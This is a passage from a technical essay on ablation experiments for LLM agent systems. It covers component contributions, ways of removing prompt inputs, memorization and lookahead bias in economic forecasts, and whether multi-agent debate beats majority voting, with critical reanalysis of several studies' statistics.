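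Liu's abstract describes components that are harmful alone but beneficial in specific combinations. Most of the evidence for this comes from a single seed, and some of the effects shrink or change sign in the ten-seed averages.

| Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA | One seed | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adding structured reasoning to tool use | −0.067 | −0.018 |
| Adding memory to tool use | −0.104 | −0.006 |
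| Removing memory from the full system (leave-one-out effect) | −0.044 | +0.007 |
| Interaction of reasoning and reflection, with tool use present | +0.126 | +0.045 |

The 16 combinations that include tool use score between 0.142 and 0.284 in the single-seed table, with a standard deviation of 0.040. A single combination's score typically varies by about as much between seeds (0.027 to 0.049 among those Liu repeated). Much of the apparent pattern in these 16 scores could therefore be chance.

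Liu's most striking example is structured reasoning, which lowers the score when added to tool use alone but raises it by 0.094 when added to planning, tool use and reflection. That gain depends on a score of 0.254 for the four components together, but they averaged 0.170 over ten seeds. Eighteen of the twenty largest violations of diminishing returns are sign reversals like this one, and Liu acknowledges that none of the twenty is individually significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

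A model without interactions also predicts the scores best. Liu's model, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding a term for every pair raised this to 93.7% but made predictions worse for combinations left out of the fit. Liu infers that developers can judge each component independently. Elsewhere, the paper argues that no single ranking of components can be reliable, because each component's effect depends on which others are present.

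The good fit is weaker evidence that the components act independently than it seems, because tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variation. Among the 16 combinations that include tool use, fixed effects for the other four components explain only 37% of the variation. The rest is some mixture of interaction and chance, which can't be separated with one seed per combination. The four weaker components may therefore interact, but these data don't establish it.

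Besides the search commands, the tool block contains the command for submitting a final answer, so agents without the block had no standard way to finish. This partly explains why they averaged 0.043, against 0.204 for agents with it. Liu notes that the Shapley value of tool use (+0.177, by far the largest) therefore reflects both search and the means of answering. The missing command also affects the other four Shapley values, because half of the comparisons behind each one come from agents that may have failed because they lacked it. A cleaner experiment would have given the command to every agent.

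Liu also reports, as an exploratory finding, a possible three-way synergy among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, with a Harsanyi dividend of +0.175. But the dividends of the three pairs are all negative (−0.119, −0.075 and −0.048), as in the system where any one component is enough. In that single seed, the three together scored 0.271, below the 0.284 of tool use alone. The three-way dividend comes mostly from the fact that adding either reasoning or reflection to tool use lowered the score by about 0.07, while adding both lowered it by only 0.013. Using the ten-seed averages for the four scores that include tool use reduces the dividend to 0.093.

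To test whether longer prompts explained the headline result, Liu replaced real components with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real components scored 0.198, compared with 0.031 with padding, and agents with four scored 0.177, compared with 0.024. Liu concludes that the content of the components matters and their length does not. But the padded scores are as low as those of agents without tools, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool block as well. Keeping the tools and padding the rest of the prompt would have been a better test of whether length does harm.

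The paraphrase test is more convincing. In three wordings of the prompts, tool use alone beat the full system by 3%, 20% and 13%. But the ranking of the six combinations changed a lot, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.49 (1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation). The order of the blocks within a prompt can also matter. In a preliminary test, the best and worst arrangements of planning and tool use differed by 62%. Results for particular combinations may therefore depend as much on phrasing as on the components.

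Liu's general claim that some smaller combination matches or beats the full system in every setting should also be read with some caution. If all 16 combinations with tool use were equally good, the full system would still score below at least one of the others 15 times out of 16 by chance. The ten-seed comparison between tool use alone and the full system is much better evidence.

The best combination also depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8B model answered 43% correctly with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five components and 22% with tool use alone. A developer who started with tool use could reach the best combination by adding one component at a time, because adding reflection raised accuracy to 33% and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%. This contradicts Liu's argument that such a developer would never find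 the best set because every single addition to tool use lowers accuracy.

### Four thousand runs on machine learning competitions

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines agents that enter Kaggle competitions, where they must analyse a dataset, train a model and submit predictions. The researchers switched components of one agent on and off in roughly 4,000 runs across 100 competitions. Repeated refinement, in which the agent runs its code and revises it based on the result, mattered most by a wide margin.

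According to a review draft of the study, the standard agent, with ten rounds of refinement and access to reference material, won a medal in 52.4% of 75 past competitions. With a single round, it won a medal in 18.7%. Removing the reference material lowered the medal rate by 11.2 percentage points.

Here several agents are themselves a component. In the multi-agent version, one agent explores the data, another builds the model and a third checks the work. The draft tests this division of labour with and without a planning step and a memory of past experiments, which makes a small full factorial design of eight combinations inside the larger study:

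| Medal rate (%) | One agent | Three agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor planning | 52.4 | 44.1 | −8.3 |
| Memory | 53.8 | 45.2 | −8.6 |
| Planning | 53.1 | 44.8 | −8.3 |
| Memory and planning | 53.2 | 43.1 | −10.1 |

Dividing the work among three agents lowers the score by about the same amount in every row, and by 9.3 points with three rounds of refinement and 9.4 with five. A developer could have learned nearly everything about this component's effect from a single comparison, unlike the effect of structured reasoning in Liu's experiment.

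The researchers nevertheless report a negative synergy. Based on their separate effects, three agents, memory and planning together should have lowered the score by 6.2 points. The draft reports a score 3.4 points below that prediction, but the scores in the table give a shortfall of 3.1. Harsanyi dividends split this shortfall into −1.6 points from the three pairs, mostly memory with planning, and −1.5 from all three together, so only about half of it depends on combining all three components.

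Even the total may be due to chance. The draft lists another configuration, "all components", with the same settings as the one with three agents, memory and planning, but it scored 38.7% rather than 43.1%. Either the two differ in a way the draft does not record, or rerunning the same configuration can change the score by 4.4 points, which is more than the reported synergy.

As in Liu's experiment, the dominant component is one that many runs need to produce any usable answer. Only a third of 500 sampled runs worked without errors, so an agent that cannot see and fix its mistakes is at a severe disadvantage. Memory and planning made little difference here, whereas planning had a negative Shapley value in Liu's HotpotQA test.

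The penalty for using three agents may depend on how the researchers connected them. In 12% of the multi-agent runs, the agents used different names for the same file. In one run, the builder couldn't find the explorer's analysis because it looked for the wrong file name, and it spent two and a half hours repeating the work. The builder therefore never saw the explorer's warning that some categories had very few examples. A stricter rule for file names might recover part of the 8.3 points lost without changing how the agents divide the work.

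## Removing text or numbers, and what to put in their place

The designs above treat a component as either on or off, but there are several ways to turn off an agent's text or figures, because the agent still receives a prompt and has to answer it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 methods of explaining machine learning models differ in three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are two ways of summarising. How an experimenter removes an input also affects the result, and can even change its sign.

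Most of the models that Covert and colleagues discuss need a value for every input, so researchers must replace any value they remove. Deletion seems simpler with a language model, which will accept a prompt with a sentence missing, but Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that even an empty prompt is a valid input that the model will answer.

Covert and colleagues also consider a removal complete only if the output no longer depends on the value removed. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test because a blurred mountain is still recognisable. Changing "inflation rose to 3.8%" to "inflation rose" also fails because the direction of the change remains.

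### Six ways to remove a sentence

Suppose an agent reads this prompt: "Inflation over the past three months was 3.1%, 3.4% and 3.8%. Employers report rising wages. Should the central bank raise, hold or lower its rate?" An experimenter could remove the inflation figures in at least six ways.

| Reference state | What replaces the first sentence |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Notice | "Inflation figures are not available for this meeting." |
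| Padding | "This line has no content and only keeps the prompt this long." |
| Neutral value | "Inflation over the past three months was 2.0%, 2.0% and 2.0%." |
| Another case | "Inflation over the past three months was 1.4%, 1.1% and 0.9%." |
| Edited counterfactual | "Inflation over the past three months was 3.8%, 3.4% and 3.1%." |

Deletion suits a developer deciding whether to keep paying for a data feed, because without the feed the agents would receive nothing in its place. The results can mislead if traces of the deleted material remain, like the stray "beige" in the Federal Reserve study. An agent may also infer from rising wages that inflation is high, so deleting the inflation figures measures only what they add to that guess.

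A notice such as "not available" shows how the committee would behave if the data failed to arrive. However, an agent may infer something from the absence itself. In autumn 2025 a government shutdown kept US statisticians from collecting October's prices, so "not available" could suggest a crisis. Some models also decline to answer. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which models sometimes said they had too little data and gave a forecast of "N/A" or 0.0. The researchers kept these few answers in their sample, but a program that reads 0.0 as a real forecast will record a prediction of zero inflation.

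Padding tests whether an input matters for its content or only for its length, as in Liu's control for longer prompts. Agents rarely see meaningless filler in normal use, and it may distract them, which would make the real sentence look more useful than it is.

Replacing the actual figures with a neutral value shows how much they matter compared with ordinary ones. But an ordinary value may not be neutral. Two per cent is the Federal Reserve's inflation target, so three months at exactly 2.0% are a good argument for Hold. Zeros would suggest an economy close to deflation. For text, an average is even harder to define.

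Figures from another meeting keep the prompt's format and length, and each is realistic on its own, but together they may not fit the text. If the experimenter picks the other meeting at random, some prompts will, for example, combine reports of rising wages with low and falling inflation, and the agent may react to the mismatch. Picking only meetings with similar text avoids most mismatches, but then the swap measures only what the figures add beyond the text. Covert and colleagues prefer this second approach in principle because it is the only one consistent with the axioms of probability. An auditor who wants to know whether the agents use the figures at all may still learn more from random swaps, since figures from similar meetings may be too close to the originals to change any decision.

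An edited counterfactual tests a narrower question, such as whether the committee would have decided differently if inflation had been falling. It does not count as a removal under Covert and colleagues' test, because reversing the inflation series leaves its average unchanged. The effect also depends on how large the edit is, and an edited sentence can contradict another sentence in the input.

### Swapping text and figures independently

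Swaps can also show which input a committee follows when text and figures disagree. Take two meetings, A and B. The central bank raised its rate at A and lowered it at B. The experimenter builds four prompts by combining the text from either meeting with the figures from either meeting, then runs the committee many times on each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of runs that decide Raise | Figures from A | Figures from B |
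|---|---|---|
| Text from A | 90% | 30% |
| Text from B | 70% | 10% |

Swapping the figures changes the share by 60 points whichever text the agents read, while swapping the text changes it by 20. This committee mostly follows the figures. The interaction is zero (90 − 30 − 70 + 10), so neither input changes the effect of the other.

The two mixed prompts have no right answer because they describe meetings that never took place, so this design measures decisions rather than accuracy. The experimenter should count all three possible decisions, because agents may respond to a conflict by choosing Hold, which a count of Raise alone would miss. The month and the rate history also belong to one meeting or the other, so the experimenter has to leave them out or swap them as further factors.

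Conflicting inputs might affect the agents for reasons that have little to do with what either input contains. A useful control is to swap inputs between two meetings that both ended in a rise. If this swap also changes many decisions, the mismatch probably causes part of the effect in the main experiment. Any two meetings can also differ in unusual ways, so the experiment needs many pairs.

Even then, the design shows only which input a committee follows when the text and figures conflict. A committee that always follows the figures in a conflict might still depend on the text when the figures are ambiguous.

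### When the text repeats the figures

The Beige Book describes prices and employment, which the inflation and unemployment figures also measure. If it reports that "prices rose quickly and employers struggled to find workers", an agent without the figures still has a rough idea of them. Leave-one-out doesn't count this shared information toward either source, so the large drop in F1 without the Beige Book may understate how much the committee used it.

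The text and the numbers overlap only partly. "Quickly" could mean 4% or 8%, and the monthly figures do not show why prices are rising. The Beige Book's interviews may also be more recent than the latest official data.

An experimenter could measure the overlap by deleting only the sentences about prices and jobs, with and without the figures, and leaving in those about lending, construction and business plans. If the deletion hurts performance only when the figures are missing too, the sentences and the figures are redundant. If it hurts just as much when the figures are there, the sentences contribute something that the figures do not.

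### What the model remembers

An agent can also draw on what its model remembers from training, which no deletion from the prompt can remove.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) measured how much economic history OpenAI's GPT-4o could recall. GPT-4o is a larger version of the model in the Federal Reserve study, and its training data ends in October 2023. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the name of an indicator and a date, and asked for the value.

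| Average error, in percentage points | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Deleting the unemployment rate from a prompt about 2015 may remove very little, because the model may already remember it. A smaller model may remember less, and an experimenter can check this by asking it the same questions.

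Deleting the date may not help either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed GPT-4o sets of about nine undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*. The model named the right year for 98.5% of the sets and the exact day for 47%. For headlines from after its training data ended, it got the year right 29% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to memorization. The model may also have worked out some dates from the people and events mentioned, but this matters little for an ablation because the text reveals the date either way.

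A model's memory of past events can make an input look less or more useful in an ablation than it would be for a new decision. If the prompt shows the month, the model may recall figures that the experimenter has deleted, which makes the figures look less useful. If the prompt hides the month, the model may infer it from the text and recall what happened next, which makes the text look more useful.

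Eliseev and Seleznev checked for remembered information by changing the date in a prompt while keeping the figures. They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are all openly available. They gave each model the Federal Reserve's interest rate, GDP growth and inflation as of one of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and asked it to forecast one of the three a year ahead. One version of the prompt used the real date and the other used February 2030. Both included an instruction not to use knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the real date.

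A model that followed the instruction should have produced the same range of forecasts for both versions. The researchers drew 100 forecasts from each, and the ranges differed for all three models on all three indicators. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they treated inflation as the greater danger and forecast higher values for all three indicators.

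In a second version of the test, the cutoff was the forecast date. Qwen3 then justified an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". Most of the explanations the researchers read didn't mention events after the forecast date, but a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it.

The test is limited because a model may respond to the date itself. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month. Comparing each real date with the same month in 2030 still left a large gap, so the month can't explain the whole result. A fake date also removes ordinary background knowledge along with knowledge of the outcome. A real forecaster in November 2008 knew about the banking crisis but not how it would end, and an experimenter would ideally remove only knowledge of the ending.

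### Can an experimenter remove the memory?

Telling the model to forget is the simplest remedy, but it works badly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time, though there were at most six of these. The researchers argue that lower accuracy after 2010 would not have proved that the instruction worked, since a model can imitate a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

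Masking names and dates has a similar weakness. The same researchers replaced the names, places, dates and numbers in the opening statements of companies' earnings calls with placeholders, and GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Economic figures can also reveal the date. For example, an unemployment rate that jumps from 4.4% to nearly 15% in a month can only be from April 2020. Even if a model fails to identify a masked case, it might still recall the case under a different prompt. Masking thorough enough to prevent recognition may also remove information the agents need to make the decision.

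Decisions made after the model's training data ended are the cleanest test of accuracy. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this in real time by estimating economic indicators before their official release. An ablation could run every condition on the same day, before anyone knows the answer. The main drawback is that there are few cases. Two years of Federal Reserve meetings provide only 16, and a committee that is right half the time would get 11 or more of them right about one time in ten. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to studies that report accuracy mainly on old cases and use a few new ones to rule out memorization. Kazinnik and Sinclair's finding of similar accuracy before and after the training cutoff is open to this objection, unless they tested many meetings after the cutoff.

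Another option is to use a model trained only on text up to a given year. *Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that economists can manage the problem by choosing their models and research designs carefully. But according to Eliseev and Seleznev, existing models of this kind are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones, so an ablation on a committee of them may not predict how a stronger committee would behave.

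Researchers who have to use old cases can at least test for lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent predictive power depends on memorization, but the test does not remove the bias.

Fictional cases have no outcomes for the agents to remember. An experimenter can invent a country, write its business reports and choose its inflation rate, then pair any report with any rate in a swap design. The agents still bring general economic knowledge, as they should. Because an invented central bank never made a real decision, these cases can show what the agents respond to but not how often they are right. They are the best choice for an auditor, but a developer who cares about accuracy will have to collect new real cases, which takes time.

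### The same component, harmful or helpful

In *LLM Features Can Hurt GNNs*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) compared one component with several reference states. Their system is a small neural network, not a committee of agents. It learned to sort medical papers from PubMed into three categories using 60 labelled examples, with each paper represented by 500 numbers that describe which words it contains. Adding 384 numbers per paper that encode an explanation written by GPT-4o-mini lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 55.1%.

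| Added to the word features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.1% |
| 384 zeros | 72.2% |
| 384 numbers derived from the word features | 69.8% |
| 384 numbers derived from GPT-4o-mini's text | 55.1% |
| 384 random numbers | 34.8% |

The text-derived features lower performance by 17.0 points compared with leaving them out, but raise it by 20.3 points compared with replacing them with random noise. The results with zeros in their place show that the extra inputs are not harmful in themselves.

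Wang and Vemuri attribute the 20.3 points to the content of the text, but the noise was also much larger in scale. A typical text-derived number had a magnitude of about 0.05, while the random numbers had a standard deviation of 1. When they rescaled the text-derived features to about the same size as the noise, accuracy was 39.5%, only 4.7 points higher than with noise.

The 17-point loss also depends on the training set having only 60 examples. With 9,858 labelled papers, the loss shrank to 0.4 points. The larger loss is therefore weak evidence about agents that read text in a prompt, since they don't have to learn how to use the text from so few examples.

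The study's Shapley value for the text-derived features is more relevant here, because it was only −2.7 points. Two other components entered the calculation: the citation links between papers and extra network layers, which have an effect only when the links are present. The published scores show how the average came about:

| Already present | Effect of adding text-derived features | Weight in the Shapley value |
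|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.4 | 1/3 |
| Citation links | +1.9 | 1/12 |
| Citation links and extra layers | +0.9 | 1/12 |
| Word features | −17.0 | 1/6 |
| Word features and citation links | −5.6 | 1/12 |
| Word features, citation links and extra layers | −4.6 | 1/4 |

The text-derived features hurt performance in every combination that included the word features. They helped only in combinations without the word features, where accuracy was around 40% or lower, too low for practical use. The Shapley value gives those combinations half the weight, so it understates the harm to any system that someone might build.

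The result here also depends on what replaces the absent features. According to the paper's description of the method, random numbers replace the text-derived features when these are absent. But the scores for word features alone match the runs with nothing added, seed by seed, so the researchers seem to have deleted the text-derived features instead. With noise in that one combination, the −17.0 would become +20.3, and the Shapley value would rise to about +3.5 even if nothing else changed.

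### Shapley values for parts of a prompt

Naudot and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each symptom in a description of a hypothetical patient. They asked GPT-4.1-mini which disease the patient probably had, then repeated the question with every combination of symptoms. They scored each combination by how similar the model's answer was to its answer to the full prompt. The values measure how much each symptom influenced the diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

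Random sampling creates a problem for such calculations. With two symptoms, A and B, the Shapley values are

φ(A) = ½ [f(A) − f(none)] + ½ [f(AB) − f(B)]

φ(B) = ½ [f(B) − f(none)] + ½ [f(AB) − f(A)]

Adding the two lines cancels f(A) and f(B) and leaves f(AB) − f(none), as the efficiency condition requires. But if the program reruns the model each time it needs a score, f(A) may be 0.9 in the first line and 0.7 in the second. That mismatch alone puts the sum off by 0.1.

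One solution is to store the first score for each combination and reuse it. This restores efficiency and saves model calls, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. Each stored score may still happen to be unusually high or low. Averaging several fresh answers gives steadier values, though they still won't add up exactly. Averaging many runs for each combination, then storing and reusing that average, gives both benefits. Experimenters should also report the spread of the runs, since the stored averages don't show it.

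Sampling also weakens the null condition in practice. When answers are random, even a symptom the model ignores will almost always change some measured score, so a small Shapley value for one sentence in a prompt is not enough to show that the sentence had any influence.

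## Removing what agents read from each other

Deleting a fact from one agent's prompt may not keep it from that agent, because another agent can mention it in a message. The messages are also a component of the system, and an experimenter can remove them in several ways, each of which measures something different.

### Votes, messages and reasons

Suppose agents A, B and C must decide whether a central bank should raise or hold its interest rate. A starts with Raise, and B and C start with Hold. A writes that energy subsidies will end next month, which will push prices up. B and C read this and switch, so all three vote for Raise.

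| What the experimenter removes | Final votes of A, B and C | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Raise, Raise, Raise | Raise |
| A's vote | (not counted), Raise, Raise | Raise |
| A's messages to B and C | Raise, Hold, Hold | Hold |
| The reasons in A's messages, but not the answer | Raise, Hold, Hold | Hold |
| All communication | Raise, Hold, Hold | Hold |

An experimenter who only recounted the votes would conclude that A made no difference, although A decided the outcome by persuading the others. B and C stay with Hold when they see only A's answer, so they were persuaded by A's reasons. Cutting all communication brings back the opening votes, but this measures the effect of the whole debate and does little to isolate A's contribution.

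A's direct effect is the effect of A's own vote, and A's transmitted effect is the effect of A's messages on how the others vote. Let f be the share of runs in which the committee decides Raise:

direct effect = f(vote counted, messages sent) − f(vote ignored, messages sent)

transmitted effect = f(vote counted, messages sent) − f(vote counted, messages withheld)

Here the direct effect is 0 and the transmitted effect is 1. Removing A altogether would mix the two.

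Withholding A's messages changes what B and C write, and their new messages may persuade A to switch to Hold. To keep this out of the measurement, the experimenter can count the vote that A cast in the full debate. Ignoring A's vote leaves two voters, who may tie, so the experimenter should choose a rule for ties in advance.

### How a removed fact comes back

Suppose all three agents have a news report about the subsidies, and the experimenter deletes it from B's prompt. B's opening answer may get worse. In the next round, though, B reads about the subsidies in A's message, so by the final vote the deletion may have no visible effect even if B is using the news.

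Scoring B in the opening round and again after the debate shows how much the debate compensates for the deletion. If the deletion lowers B's accuracy by 20 points in the opening round and by 5 points after the debate, the debate has made up for 15 points. Blocking A's messages to B may not prevent this, because C can repeat A's argument one round later. An agent's own earlier answers can also reintroduce deleted information. In many debates the prompt includes the agent's previous answer, so if the experimenter deletes a text only from the second round onwards, the agent can still read what it wrote about that text in the first round.

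To test whether the committee needs a fact, the experimenter has to delete it from every prompt from the start of the run, then search the transcripts to check that it is gone. Deleting it from only one prompt tests whether the committee needs that extra copy.

### Debate against voting

In the Federal Reserve study, debate raised macro F1 by 0.061 over the agents' opening votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. Five agents running on the same small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions from seven benchmarks. The study compared a majority vote among their opening answers, the ablated condition, with three forms of debate, each lasting two, three or five rounds: agents read everyone's answers, agents read only some of them, or a central agent combined the answers in each round.

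The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For each model, "debate" is whichever of the nine settings had the highest average.

| | Qwen alone | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama alone | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
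| Formal logic | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Choosing the better reply (HH-RLHF) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.05 | 73.77 | 76.91 | 62.03 | 69.90 | 72.42 |

For both models, voting has a higher average than the best of nine debate settings, even though choosing that setting after seeing the scores favours debate. More rounds of debate mostly lowered scores. When every Qwen agent read all the answers, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. In six of the nine Qwen settings, debate did not beat a single agent, although Choi and colleagues write that it consistently did.

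For Llama, voting beat debate on six of the seven benchmarks. For Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K, and on the other five benchmarks debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. The arithmetic set has only 100 questions but accounts for most of the difference between the two overall averages.

Choi and colleagues also compared voting and debate with other agents. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debate scored almost the same on GSM8K and exactly the same on HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most about 1.5 points. When they gave the small Qwen agents different professions, debate reached 84.2% on the medical questions and voting 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, the agents with professions scored higher with voting (93.7%) than with debate (89.0%).

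The way a program extracts the final answer from an agent's text can affect measured accuracy more than debate does. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they used the extraction method from an earlier debate study, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of the gains earlier researchers credited to debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

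### Why talking might not help

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In the next round, it reads five answers, including its own previous one, and adds 1 to the matching count for each.

If all five agents share this belief, on average 3 of their 5 answers are right. The expected counts are then 6 and 4, so the expected belief stays at 6/10 = 0.6. In a particular round, though, four right answers would raise the belief to 0.7, and only one right answer would lower it to 0.4.

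The same thing happens with other numbers. If the counts add up to S, the belief in the right answer is p, and the agent reads n answers, then

expected new belief = (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. If debate works this way, on average it moves individual agents towards the truth as much as away from it.

The proof works only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds when all agents start with the same belief and read everyone's answers. It can fail when each agent reads only some of the others, as in the sparse debates where Llama got its best debate score. If agents start with different beliefs, the group's average belief is still a martingale as long as everyone reads everyone and all agents' counts have the same total.

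The assumption that every answer adds exactly 1 to a count is more questionable. It gives a careful proof the same weight as a guess, so the model leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, that a good argument might persuade.

The result also applies to each agent's belief, not the committee's vote. In the example, a majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 66.7% afterwards, even though the average belief is still 0.6. All the agents have updated on the same five answers, so they now tend to be wrong together. On a harder question, where the belief in the right answer starts at 0.4, the exchange raises the majority's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3% by the same arithmetic.

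To test the theory, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents across rounds, which they describe as essentially flat. Between the first and fifth rounds, Qwen's accuracy changed by about one point or less on four of the benchmarks, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The researchers also stored the state of a debate on the logic questions, ran the next round from that state five times, and compared the average result with the stored accuracy. The differences ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 points. Repeating a round from the same state is a good way to separate the effect of a single exchange from the luck of one run.

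The largest change came with the first exchange, when the average Qwen agent's accuracy on the arithmetic questions fell from 81.4% to 54.0%. On GSM8K it fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. A martingale would not produce drops this large, and voting's lead with Qwen comes from these two benchmarks. Something about reading other agents' work seems to have made these agents worse at calculating. The researchers do not explain why. One possible cause is their limit of 512 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, which an agent could use up while discussing its peers.

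Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour correct answers. In one version, agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another they adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. With Qwen, these rules raised the average score of the two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still below the 76.9% of a plain vote. A third version, which froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, scored between 82% and 84% in most settings. This version can't be used in practice because it requires the right answer in advance, but its score indicates how often some agent found the right answer and the committee failed to adopt it.

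### When one argument outweighs four votes

A theory by Hu and colleagues comes to a more favourable conclusion about debate. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set it beside the martingale result. In this theory θ stands for the idea behind an answer, such as a method of solution, rather than for a stance. An agent treats its peers' messages as evidence about which idea is right:

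P(next answer) ∝ Σ P(next answer | θ) × P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

The sum runs over all possible ideas, x is the question, and z₁ to zₙ are the previous round's messages. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose there are two ideas, the right method and a common mistake, and the question alone puts the odds of the right method to the mistake at 2 to 3. Four agents give the wrong answer, and each of these answers is 1.5 times as likely under the mistake. A fifth agent gives a derivation that is 20 times as likely under the right method. The odds become 2/3 × 20 / 1.5⁴, or about 2.6 to 1, so the right method has a probability of 72%, although a vote would have favored the wrong answer four to one.

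If the fifth agent had sent its answer without the derivation, and that answer was only 1.5 times as likely under the right method, the probability would be about 16%. An ablation that removes reasons and keeps answers should therefore have no effect under the counting model, but might have a large effect under this one.

Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat the opening vote under certain conditions, one of which is that at least one opening answer fits the true idea better than it fits any other idea. The other conditions matter because a wrong derivation that looks convincing would have just as much force in the formula. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that eloquent but incorrect arguments can beat sound ones. According to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), a judge hearing two agents disagree will reach the right answer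 if each agent argues more persuasively when it is right. Whether language models do this has to be tested, and the answer may differ between tasks.

The formula also handles repetition poorly. It multiplies the evidence from all messages as if the agents had reached their answers independently, but agents running on one model often share a mistake. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same theory to explain how debate can create echo chambers, since repeated answers quickly come to dominate.

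Yoa and colleagues argue that the theories are compatible. In their account, debate among similar agents that all read each other neither helps nor hurts on average, but it does help when an agent has something informative to add.

### Confidence and diversity

If that is right, debate should improve when the opening answers differ more or when agents know whom to trust. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried both. They drew a larger pool of answers and started the debate with a set that included as many different ones as possible. They also trained agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. They report that these methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks.

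Starting with a diverse set of answers hides how common each answer was. If six answers in a pool of ten are "42" and the other four all differ, a selection of five different answers contains "42" only once, and the agents lose a useful clue about which answer is right. The proof leaves out this problem by assuming that a larger number of different answers never lowers the chance of success. The method also draws extra answers, so a fair comparison would let the majority vote use them too.

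In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed messages during the debate. After each round, a separate agent picked the answers that disagreed most with each other and with the majority, and only these went into the next round's prompts. The prompts also showed the previous majority answer and a measure of how certain each agent had been. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six benchmarks.

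| Model | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Ordinary debate beat voting with two models and lost with the other two. One of its wins was with Llama-3.1-8B, but Choi and colleagues found voting clearly ahead with the same model, and the two studies share six benchmarks. Whether debate beats voting therefore seems to depend on details such as prompts and answer extraction.

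Filtered debate performed best with all four models. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of its three changes separately, the certainty scores and the majority answer. Neither did as well as filtered debate, which suggests that the filter contributes something. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the filter alone, so its own effect remains unclear.

They also give a formula for why similar messages add little. If N answers have equal reliability and a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

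N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

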